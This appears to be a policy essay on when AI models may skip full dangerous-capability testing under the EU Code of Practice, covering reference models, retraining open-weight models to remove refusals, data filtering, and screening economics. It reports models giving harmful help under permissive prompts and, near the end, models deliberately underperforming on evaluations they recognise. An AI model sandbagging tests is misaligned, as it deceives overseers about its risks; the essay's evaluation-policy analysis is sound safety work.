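That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than o3 did. The tests used a system prompt (standing instructions that apply throughout a conversation) that encouraged such cooperation. In most cases a simple, direct request was then enough, and the models usually gave detailed help, including on terrorist attacks and spyware.

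The misuse scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, between an automated tester and each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model it was judging. Bowman and colleagues found its scores most consistently reasonable for high-stakes misuse, though not completely reliable. They had relaxed some external filters, so the results describe the model's own behaviour, and a finished product's filters might have blocked some of the answers. Bias is a less likely explanation for the results, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI, because its researchers rated o3 as highly as their own best models on most tests.

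OpenAI replied that the findings broadly matched its own efforts to reduce forbidden content, and that GPT-5 was significantly better in this respect.

OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-4.1 was no more capable than o3. But GPT-4.1 was more likely to help with harmful requests, which could prevent it from counting as similarly safe to o3 under the Code. Heidecke's published defence did not address how likely either model was to help with misuse.

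GPT-4.1 was on sale before July 2025, so it could serve as a safe reference model today unless Anthropic's findings count as reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It also shows how long a model can remain available. OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but the company's *Model Release Notes* listed no change for developers at that time. Developers can write their own system prompts, as Anthropic's testers did.

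### Smaller models in the same family

The Code's rule on similarly safe models is partly meant for families of models, or at least applies most naturally to them. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. Once the company has shown that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can build on that work for the smaller two if it gives them similar safeguards.

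The condition about safeguards is essential. A developer that wants to give a small model lighter safeguards than a larger one has to test the small model itself. When Anthropic released the small Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it gave the model lighter safeguards than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, after testing Haiku 4.5 and concluding that it posed only a limited CBRN risk. Anthropic could not have relied on a finding that Sonnet 4.5 was safe, because that finding would have depended partly on the safeguards Anthropic was removing.

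OpenAI often covers a family of models in one document. Its system card for GPT-5 concentrates on two models and puts the evaluations of the others in an appendix. With GPT-5.6, it classified the small, cheap Luna as High in biology and cyber, like the flagship. OpenAI also now publishes reports for less capable models, such as the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which has sections on forbidden content, attempts to bypass safeguards, and health.

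Google DeepMind has relied on tests of other models in two ways. It cleared an image model built on Gemini 3 Flash by citing tests of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it cleared Gemini 3.8 Flash by citing tests of the older 3.7 Flash. The case for the image model is stronger in principle, at least for knowledge of biology, because the more capable model provides an upper limit. Developers usually try to improve on their older models, so 3.7 Flash provides no such limit for 3.8 Flash, and the exemption for 3.8 Flash depends entirely on Google DeepMind's claim of no material increase in capability.

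### When must a developer test again?

A model can also change so much that an earlier assessment no longer applies to it. The Code requires providers to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify. Providers can set these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, or the tools available to the model. If the results are worrying, the provider must examine the model more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment.

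The provider must also do a full assessment whenever it has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include further training, new tools, more computation for each answer, and new uses. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. Better test methods can also trigger a reassessment, even if the model hasn't changed.

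METR's template suggests a light evaluation each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of further training, and before the model gets new tools or more teams get access to it. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods, so if a new method lets a model learn twice as much from the same number of operations, its effective compute is about twice as high.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies commit to checking whether their models are approaching dangerous levels of capability. They differ in what triggers a check. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no fixed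 compute multiple, but it covers updates and distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable, as well as significant changes to how people can use a model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it.

A fixed multiple is easy to check, but a developer can make a model much better at hacking with a small amount of specialised training. OpenAI's approach could include that model if someone notices the improvement. The two approaches work best together. Compute and elapsed time set the latest date for a new assessment, and quick tests trigger an earlier one if the model improves sooner.

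### Benchmarks that can't tell two models apart

A benchmark can't reliably compare two models if it is too easy for them. If both score 98%, one may still be far better at harder work. OpenAI calls this saturation and says it regularly updates its evaluations as a result. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out saturated ones, though the Code gives no cut-off.

A lightweight test can also miss an improvement because it measures the wrong skill. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on security puzzles but was clearly better at attacking simulated networks. An evaluator who compared the two on the puzzles alone would have judged them equally capable, but OpenAI classified the newer model as High.

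METR cautions that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm. This is a serious weakness in the Code's comparison, which accepts light-weight benchmarks because they take few resources to run. The template also uses comparison to add precautions. If a model performs about as well on biology benchmarks as models whose developers have already taken special biological precautions, the company presumes that its model needs them too, unless better evidence shows otherwise. This use of comparison is safer because a mistake leads to unnecessary precautions rather than a missed danger.

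### Uneven abilities

A model that is weaker overall isn't necessarily weaker at everything. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that, on questions about people, o3 gave more correct answers than the older o1 (59% against 47%) but hallucinated about twice as often (33% against 16%). Which model ranks higher on dangerous capabilities can also depend on the measure.

The argument that a smaller model must be safer is strongest when the harm depends on stored knowledge, because a model with fewer parameters can usually store less. On a set of short factual questions, the small o4-mini answered 20% correctly and the larger o3 answered 49%. A small model is therefore unlikely to know more virology than a large one from the same family, unless its developer trained it on the subject.

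The argument is weaker for cyber, where a model can look things up, run tools and try again after a failure. For example, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found more flaws in the V8 software than the larger Claude Opus 4.6 did.

### Unequal effort in the two tests

Scores are comparable only if testers tried equally hard with both models. If they gave the reference model good tools and ample computation but gave the new model a basic set-up, the new model could score lower only because they drew out less of its ability. Developers should retest both models under the same conditions instead of comparing new results with figures from an old report.

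Weak elicitation in the original assessment is a separate problem, because even a perfect comparison between the two models cannot correct it. If testers underestimated the reference model and wrongly judged its risks acceptable, anyone relying on that judgment will make the same mistake about an equally capable new model. The Code says the safety margin should allow for testers failing to bring out a model's full ability, but a margin of a few points would not make up for, for example, having tested the reference model without tools.

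Outsiders can judge whether a developer is right to rely on tests of another model only if developers report how they tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's requirements. One entry records flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores from up to five attempts in some CBRN tests. A developer that relies on an old assessment should publish at least this much detail about it.

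Price also affects the comparison. Suppose a reference model completes a task in 60% of attempts, while a small model that costs a tenth as much succeeds in only 20%. With the money for one attempt by the reference, an attacker could buy ten by the small model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The small model scores far lower per attempt, but repeated attempts give it an 89% chance of success for the same money. Repetition helps only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded and can tolerate the failures. Those conditions often hold when searching for software flaws, but much less often in laboratory work, where each failed attempt uses up time and materials.

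### Small increases that add up

Each model in a series may be only slightly more capable than the one before. Suppose four successive updates each multiply effective compute by 1.8. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor would never reach METR's trigger, a doubling of effective compute, even though the last model has about 10.5 times (1.8⁴) the effective compute of the original.

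The same can happen with benchmark scores. If a provider dismisses a gain of two percentage points as minor in each of six successive updates, the final model scores 12 points higher than the one specialists examined.

The Code partly guards against this by requiring any reference model released after July 2025 to have completed the full assessment. The natural reading is that a model that skipped outside evaluation because of an earlier comparison has not completed the full assessment, so it can't serve as a reference for the next model. But the Code doesn't say so expressly, and a provider might argue that an assessment with permitted omissions is still complete.

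The AI Office could settle this by requiring providers to compare every new model with the last fully tested one. In the example of the six updates, the second update would already be four points above that model, and the provider would have to explain why such a gain was still minor.

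## What can make a narrow model dangerous after release?

A developer or regulator who exempts a model judges it as it stands at release. Other people may then train it further, connect it to new tools, let it work for longer or combine it with other models. Each change can widen the model's scope, and how many are possible depends on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or publishes its parameters.

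### Retraining a model for harm before releasing it

OpenAI had to consider such changes in August 2025, when it released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the version they published. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could, then measured how dangerous it had become.

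The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 security puzzles. They left out AI self-improvement because they considered the model far from a High capability level in that area.

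Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained models with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High in both fields. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3. The retrained model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most tests another open-weight model already came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

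In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model improved on the hardest puzzles by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3. Neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too early. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

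The study may still underestimate what a determined attacker could do. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss and tested the other models as published.

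The reassuring result applies to a model from mid-2025. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so the same experiment on a leading one could turn out differently. No developer appears to have published a comparable study of a newer model, although the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release. It also warns that current safeguards typically fail against other changes users can make, such as merging two models or editing one directly.

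The clearest lesson for exemptions is that training a model to refuse questions outside its field does not narrow its scope, because anyone who has its parameters can undo that training. The cyber result is harder to generalise. Gpt-oss gained little partly because OpenAI had already trained it extensively to use tools, and a model without that training might gain much more.

Worst-case training like OpenAI's matters most when a narrow open-weight model would be a better starting point than the alternatives, as an advanced model of proteins or genomes might be. Other narrow models may not need it. Someone could in principle retrain a speech transcriber to answer virology questions, but it would be much easier to start with a free general model that already knows some virology.

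### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Evo 2's developers excluded some viruses from its training data to limit what users could recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach on language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents that touched on potential biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

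To avoid working with dangerous material, the team tested the models' "proxy" knowledge, meaning relatively harmless facts related to biological threats. The filtered models did no better than chance in the test format hardest to pass by guessing, but their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

The effect also lasted unusually long. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (each step is one adjustment of the parameters) on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. Safeguards added after a model's main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid the strongest of the older safeguards that the team tested.

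Ten thousand steps is still not much for a determined attacker, since each of the team's fine-tuning runs took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The proxy documents and test questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

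Filtering training data gives much less protection when someone supplies the missing information while using the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer by reading the summary of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when given the summaries. A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore recover much of the information its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for the information themselves gain less from such a model, though it could still help them understand what they found.

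OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some of the biology data from training achieves little. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction.

Later work found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, with an equivalent figure of about one-thirtieth. Even the largest model is small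 by current standards, and Rathi and Radford say they could not afford to train models big enough to study actual dangerous capabilities.

Token filtering also works less well if developers introduce it partway through training, according to Rathi and Radford. *DETER* (2026), which explores ways to make a subject harder for a model to learn later, cites this finding.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why the Deep Ignorance models were so slow to relearn. A model's parameter values can be changed without changing its outputs, and this alone can change which of two models relearns a subject faster under a particular attack. The argument covers only certain attacks and training budgets, but it means that slow relearning in one experiment does not prove that the missing data is the whole reason, or that another attack would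 be equally slow.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a developer probably couldn't filter hacking ability out of a coding model without ruining the product.

### Adding tools and computation

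A new tool can change what a model can do more than retraining does. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's gains in biology to web browsing and to removing refusals, neither of which required teaching it much new biology. If a developer adds a browser after testing a model, the tests don't cover the system it sells.

Users can also let a model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity, usually with 10 to 1,000 times the standard token limit. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models generally scored higher at the larger budgets. A test with a fixed token limit may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. In the cyber tests, however, the models learned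 whether each answer was correct, which real attackers don't always find out.

Extra computation helps with some tasks more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on an offensive security benchmark rose unevenly with spending, but extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive one. Asking several copies of gpt-oss the same biology question and taking the most common answer did not help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level security puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

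*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing legal compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model.

### Language models that operate biology software

A language model can supply some of the skill needed to use biology software, so testing the two separately may miss what they can do together.

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, note that biosecurity researchers had mostly tested the two kinds of model in isolation. They divided a dual-use protein-design project into a planning task and eight practical tasks, and gave 15 language models ten attempts at each. They withheld the hazardous details from publication. Eleven specialists did three of the same tasks without AI help. The average scores, out of 1, include partial credit:

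| Participant | Planning the project | Operating the design software | Choosing the best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Specialists | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The two best models matched or beat the specialists on most of these tasks. However, specialists experienced with such tools scored 0.94 at operating the software, higher than any model. GPT-OSS 120B wrote the best plan but failed almost completely to carry it out, so a tester who looked only at written answers would have badly overestimated its ability.

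Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to complete every practical task perfectly at least once. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates for the eight tasks. Four of Gemini 3 Pro's were 100%, and the others give:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.027

By this estimate, the model would succeed in about one attempt in 37. The real success rate could be lower, because the researchers had installed the software in advance and supplied the correct results of earlier steps where a task needed them. But a person who corrected the model's mistakes could raise it considerably. Nobody made the proteins to test whether the designs worked.

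Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every task, so the study doesn't show what they could do.

In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the specialised tools add. They asked 15 more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to propose changes to proteins in 30 scenarios, then compared the proposals with laboratory measurements that other scientists had already published. This avoided making anything dangerous.

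Without tools, 21.4% of the models' proposals ranked among the riskiest tenth of the measured changes, about twice the share expected from random choices. With tools and several rounds of revision, the share rose to 23.5%. The average risk score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 standard deviations above the mean of the measured changes.

The increase of about an eighth of a standard deviation looks modest, though Wang and colleagues call it a significant amplification. They can't tell how much of it came from the tools, because results from their comparison group, which revised its proposals without tools, were too noisy to be reliable. The models ran with little reasoning time, so the test may have understated their ability. Their strong performance without tools is more worrying than the increase.

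*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every language-model agent tested outscored the median expert on three tasks combining biology and software, some of which are dual-use. The agents did worse when a task required new reasoning instead of published knowledge.

None of these studies compared novices with and without such a combination, so none establishes that a novice could use it to cause harm. They do weaken the argument that a biology tool can be exempted because only experts can operate it. A developer who relies on that argument should connect the tool to a strong language model and test whether the argument still holds. The developer should repeat the test over time, because language models can get better at operating the tool even if the tool never changes.

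### How hard testers must try under the European Code

The EU Code of Practice's rules on elicitation cover some of these changes. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, providers must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. Their effort must match the abilities of likely misusers and the way they expect the model to be used. The Code's examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning.

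If a company sells a model with a web browser and a long token limit, testing it without them would not match the expected use. Matching likely misusers means considering what those people could do with the model, whatever the company intends. For a hosted model, a misuser might be someone who gets past the filters and makes thousands of attempts. For an open-weight model, likely misusers include people who can retrain it, so a provider probably could not meet the standard without an experiment like the one on gpt-oss.

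The standard doesn't specify how much skill or money a provider should assume a misuser has. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget that few criminals have but a state could easily exceed. A provider can run much cheaper tests if it assumes that only amateurs will misuse the model, so that assumption needs as much scrutiny as the test scores.

The standard also applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. If a large language model can operate a protein-design tool, the language model's provider may have to test the combination, but the tool's developer usually won't have to. The Code's retesting triggers also leave a gap for open-weight models, because a provider may never learn what people have done with their copies.

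### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

Much retraining is legitimate, as when a hospital or software company adapts a general model to its own work. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the Commission assumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

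If a model with systemic risk took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company that spent more than 10^25 FLOP modifying it would become a provider. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, that company would have the full duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, including adversarial testing. If the original had no systemic risk, the new provider's duties would cover only the modification, for example documenting the extra training data. The criterion applies only to other companies, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, because the original provider's later training counts towards the same model.

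The one-third criterion is far too high to detect most dangerous retraining. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, the attackers' training used about 305 million tokens, and the original training used 550 billion:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

Since the model's size stayed the same, the attack took roughly 0.06% of the original compute. It undid every earlier kind of safeguard the team tested, but would have had to be about 600 times longer to reach a third of the original compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that thresholds based on the size of a modification miss small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards, and that a company can stop just below the threshold. Connecting a model to new software may need no training at all, so the criterion would not cover it.

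The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could find that a smaller modification changed a model significantly, but companies can't easily predict when it would. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that it is still unclear how much change creates a new general-purpose model, and mentions a proposal to judge modifications by how far they alter a model's behaviour. Behaviour would be a better guide to danger than compute, but much harder for a small company to measure.

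Changing the threshold would make little difference to criminals, because they are unlikely to notify the Commission that they have become providers. The rule is useful for companies that modify models openly. The main chance to assess the danger of secret modifications is before the original developer publishes the parameters.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The provider can limit what goes in and comes out, decide which tools to connect, watch for misuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, these decisions pass to whoever downloads it.

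| Change | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Only if the provider offers it | Anyone with the hardware and data |
| Tools | The provider chooses those it runs, though customers may connect their own | Anyone can connect them |
| More computation | The provider can limit it | Limited only by the user's budget |
| Combination with other models | The provider can restrict it | No restriction |
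| Withdrawal | Possible | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

A restriction on use can therefore support an exemption for a hosted product if the provider enforces the restriction technically. For example, a company that uses a general language model to sort customer complaints could omit biology tests for that service if the service returned only one of 12 category labels. The same reasoning applies to a program that only takes in code and lists flaws. A contract term forbidding questions about viruses would not be enough, because a customer could ignore it.

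The same model needs biology tests if the company publishes its parameters, since users could remove the restriction to 12 labels and ask it anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, whose providers have more control and better monitoring. It adds that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove the safeguards. That reduces casual misuse, but even one capable and determined user may be an unacceptable risk when the harm could be a biological weapon.

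Restrictions that depend on hosting may not last. A provider might let customers fine-tune the model, a thief might steal the parameters, or the company might publish an old model that no longer earns money. In any of these cases, the complaint sorter's exemption would no longer hold, even if nobody had changed the model.

A developer can also seek an exemption for an open-weight model, but it has to show that the model would remain harmless after the kinds of retraining and combination that a capable misuser could manage, or at least be no more useful to an attacker than what is already free. A small model that removes noise from recordings could easily meet that standard, but a general model trained to discuss only cooking could not.

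## How should a claim of exemption be proved and checked?

A developer who claims an exemption is predicting that full testing would find nothing worrying. A regulator could give every candidate a quick test, called a screen, and red-team only the models that show signs of a dangerous ability. This would cost less than fully testing every model, without requiring the regulator to accept every developer's prediction. How well it works depends on how often the screen misses a dangerous model and whether anyone independent checks the developer's account.

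### Benchmarks first, red teams second

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) combines two kinds of test. Open benchmarks are published sets of questions and answers. They cost little to run, but their accuracy is limited because they leave out security-sensitive details. In a closed red-team evaluation, specialists in CBRN weapons or cyber attacks test the model in private. This costs more but is more accurate because the specialists can use the sensitive details.

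Barrett and colleagues want researchers to compare benchmarks with red-teaming before anyone relies on benchmarks, the cheaper method. One or more well-resourced groups would run both kinds of test on a range of models at or near the frontier and see how closely the scores agree. If the agreement is strong, as Barrett and colleagues expect, developers should run the benchmarks often during development and send any model with a high score to a red team.

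For exemptions, the agreement matters most among models with low scores, because a dangerous model that scores low goes on sale untested, while a harmless one that scores high only wastes some of a red team's time. A strong overall correlation could hide such dangerous models. Large general models tend to be better at most things, so their scores on both tests rise together, but a small model trained intensively on one kind of attack might fail the general questions and still prove dangerous when specialists test it. The comparison should therefore include narrow models and report how many dangerous ones the benchmark missed.

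Developers could also cheat by training a model on a version of the benchmark, a possibility Barrett and colleagues discuss. A developer who wants an exemption could do this to teach the model wrong answers. Keeping some of the questions secret makes that harder.

### The dual-trigger proposal

Vanschoren (2025) proposes a similar design in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study is about how the EU should decide which general-purpose models have systemic risk. It is an outside expert's advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

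The two triggers are a model's general capability and its tendency to cause particular harms, which safety benchmarks would measure. Vanschoren wants both because a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyber attack.

To limit the cost, the testing would have two tiers. In Tier 1, every general-purpose model would take a set of inexpensive capability benchmarks, plus quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in conversations with simulated users. A model that scored below a minimum threshold and showed no warning signs of those two risks would generally be exempt from further safety benchmarks, unless its developer designed it for a highly sensitive field or someone uses it in one.

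Tier 2 would cover models above the threshold, as well as models of any general capability meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. These models would undergo more rigorous benchmark tests for specific risks, including CBRN and cyber offence. A multidisciplinary group of experts would set the threshold, and Vanschoren suggests updating the benchmarks about every six months. Human red-teamers would still be needed, because a fixed set of questions can't cover every harm and a skilled adversary may find a way round it.

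The proposal has a gap for narrow models. Tier 1 tests directly for manipulation and loss of control but not for biology or hacking, so a model that was mediocre overall but excellent at finding software flaws could pass. The exception for sensitive fields would catch it only if it was designed for security work or known to be used for it, but an adversary could use it for hacking in either case or neither. Adding a short set of cyber tasks and biology questions to Tier 1 would largely close the gap with little extra work.

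Safety benchmarks measure a model's willingness to produce dangerous output as well as its ability. AI Luminate, a benchmark Vanschoren describes, tests how well a model resists prompts meant to produce dangerous or illegal output, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. A model that passes may be able to produce the output but refuse to. A pass is therefore poor evidence for exempting an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away.

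### Lighter tests under the European Code

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) also combines light and heavy testing, but a provider must complete the full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, even if the model passed a light test. The light tests at the provider's trigger points can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations. Comparing the model with a safe reference model can reduce the work of the full assessment.

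The Code allows a simpler method if it can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk, but a screen that misses one dangerous model in ten doesn't meet that standard. An explanation of why the harm is impossible might meet it, for example if a model can only output numbers that move a robot arm and has no network connection. Under the Code, providers should also take a precautionary approach where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, so they can't dismiss a risk just because they lack evidence about it.

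| Design | Which models take the light test | What leads to heavier testing |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Foundation models, often during development | A high score on a dual-use benchmark |
| Joint Research Centre study | All general-purpose models | High general capability, red flags, or a high-risk field |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, at trigger points | Worrying results; full assessment before release in any case |

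None of the three covers a specialised biology model well. The two European designs apply only to general-purpose models, and Barrett and colleagues designed theirs for foundation models that can answer questions. The same method would still work for biology models with a different screen.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 developers each ask to exempt a narrow model, and one of the 100 models is dangerous. A screen catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. All the figures in this example are invented. On average, the number of models that need full testing is:

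(1 × 0.9) + (99 × 0.1) = 10.8

The red team therefore tests about 11 models instead of 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of missing the dangerous one. If screening costs $5,000 per model and full testing costs $500,000 per model, the total cost falls from $50 million to about $5.9 million.

A flag is weak evidence of danger, so a regulator shouldn't ban a model for failing a screen. A flagged model has only about an 8% chance (0.9 ÷ 10.8) of being dangerous, because there are so many more safe models to flag by mistake. A pass is more informative, since it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from one in 100 to about one in 890.

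Changing the figures changes what a pass is worth:

| Group of models | Screen catches | Screen wrongly flags | Full tests needed | Chance of missing at least one dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, one dangerous | 90% | 10% | 11 | 10% |
| 100, one dangerous | 50% | 10% | 10 | 50% |
| 100, one dangerous | 99% | 30% | 31 | 1% |
| 100, ten dangerous | 90% | 10% | 18 | 65% |
| 10,000, one dangerous | 90% | 10% | 1,001 | 10% |

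A poor screen that catches only half the dangerous models leads to about as many full tests as a good one, so a regulator can't judge a screen by how much work it saves. Setting a lower bar for flagging a model, as in the third row, makes missing a dangerous model much less likely but nearly triples the red team's work. The extra work is justified for biological weapons, where one miss could be disastrous.

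The fourth row might describe advanced tools for designing proteins or genomes. About 82 of the 100 models pass, and on average one of those is dangerous. A model from this group that passes the screen is slightly more likely to be dangerous than an untested model from the original group. A pass that would justify exempting a coding assistant from biology tests might therefore not justify exempting a genome-design tool.

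### When can a developer skip the screen?

In the last row of the table, the red team would carry out about 1,000 full tests to look for a single dangerous model. Nearly all the flags would be false alarms, but screening could still be worthwhile if the dangerous model might do enough harm. The decision comes down to comparing, for each model, the harm that screening would prevent on average with what it would cost:

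*p* × *s* × *H* > *c* + *q* × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous models the screen catches, and *H* is the average harm from releasing a dangerous model, including cases where nobody misuses it. The cost of the screen is *c*, the chance that the screen flags the model is *q*, and the cost of full testing is *F*. The formula assumes that full testing always finds the danger and that finding it prevents the harm.

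With the invented costs above and a screen that catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%, screening is worthwhile if the average harm exceeds:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Average harm above which screening pays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $6.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $610 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $61 billion |

Suppose an engineered epidemic would cost $10 trillion, and a dangerous model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to one. The expected harm from a dangerous model is then $10 billion. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous, its expected harm is $1 million, and screening is worth paying for. At a one-in-a-million chance, the expected harm is only $10,000, and screening is not worth paying for. Exemption without screening is therefore defensible for a model that sharpens photographs, whose chance of helping with a biological weapon is close to zero, but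 much harder to defend for a model that designs proteins.

Nobody knows these chances precisely, and developers benefit from low estimates. A regulator could set the estimates by type of model instead of accepting each developer's figure. To skip the screen, a developer would then have to show that its model belonged to a type with almost no chance of being dangerous, usually by explaining why the model can't take in the question or express the answer.

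### What a negative result can't show

Testers would have to measure the 90% figure in the example, and they have few dangerous models to test the screen on. If a screen caught nine of ten models that red teams had found dangerous, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%.

A regulator could look for missed cases by sending a random sample of exempted models to a red team, but a small sample would reveal little. If the red team tested 30 models and found none dangerous, up to about 10% of the exempted models could still be dangerous. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean results, far more than any red team could manage with full tests.

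A model may also perform differently when it detects a test. Samwald and colleagues list the ability to recognize an evaluation among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. Such a model could, for example, get a misleadingly low score by deliberately underperforming, as Apollo Research found GPT-5.3-Codex did.

Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem. If a screen misses 10% of dangerous models purely by chance, a second, independent screen reduces the misses to 1%. But a model that recognises both screens as tests may do badly on both, and the second then adds nothing. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning or internal activity. If a little training on harmless questions from the same field raises the score sharply, the model may have been underperforming deliberately.

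This concern applies mainly to capable general models and specialised versions of them. There is little reason to think that a speech transcriber, for example, would detect a biology test.

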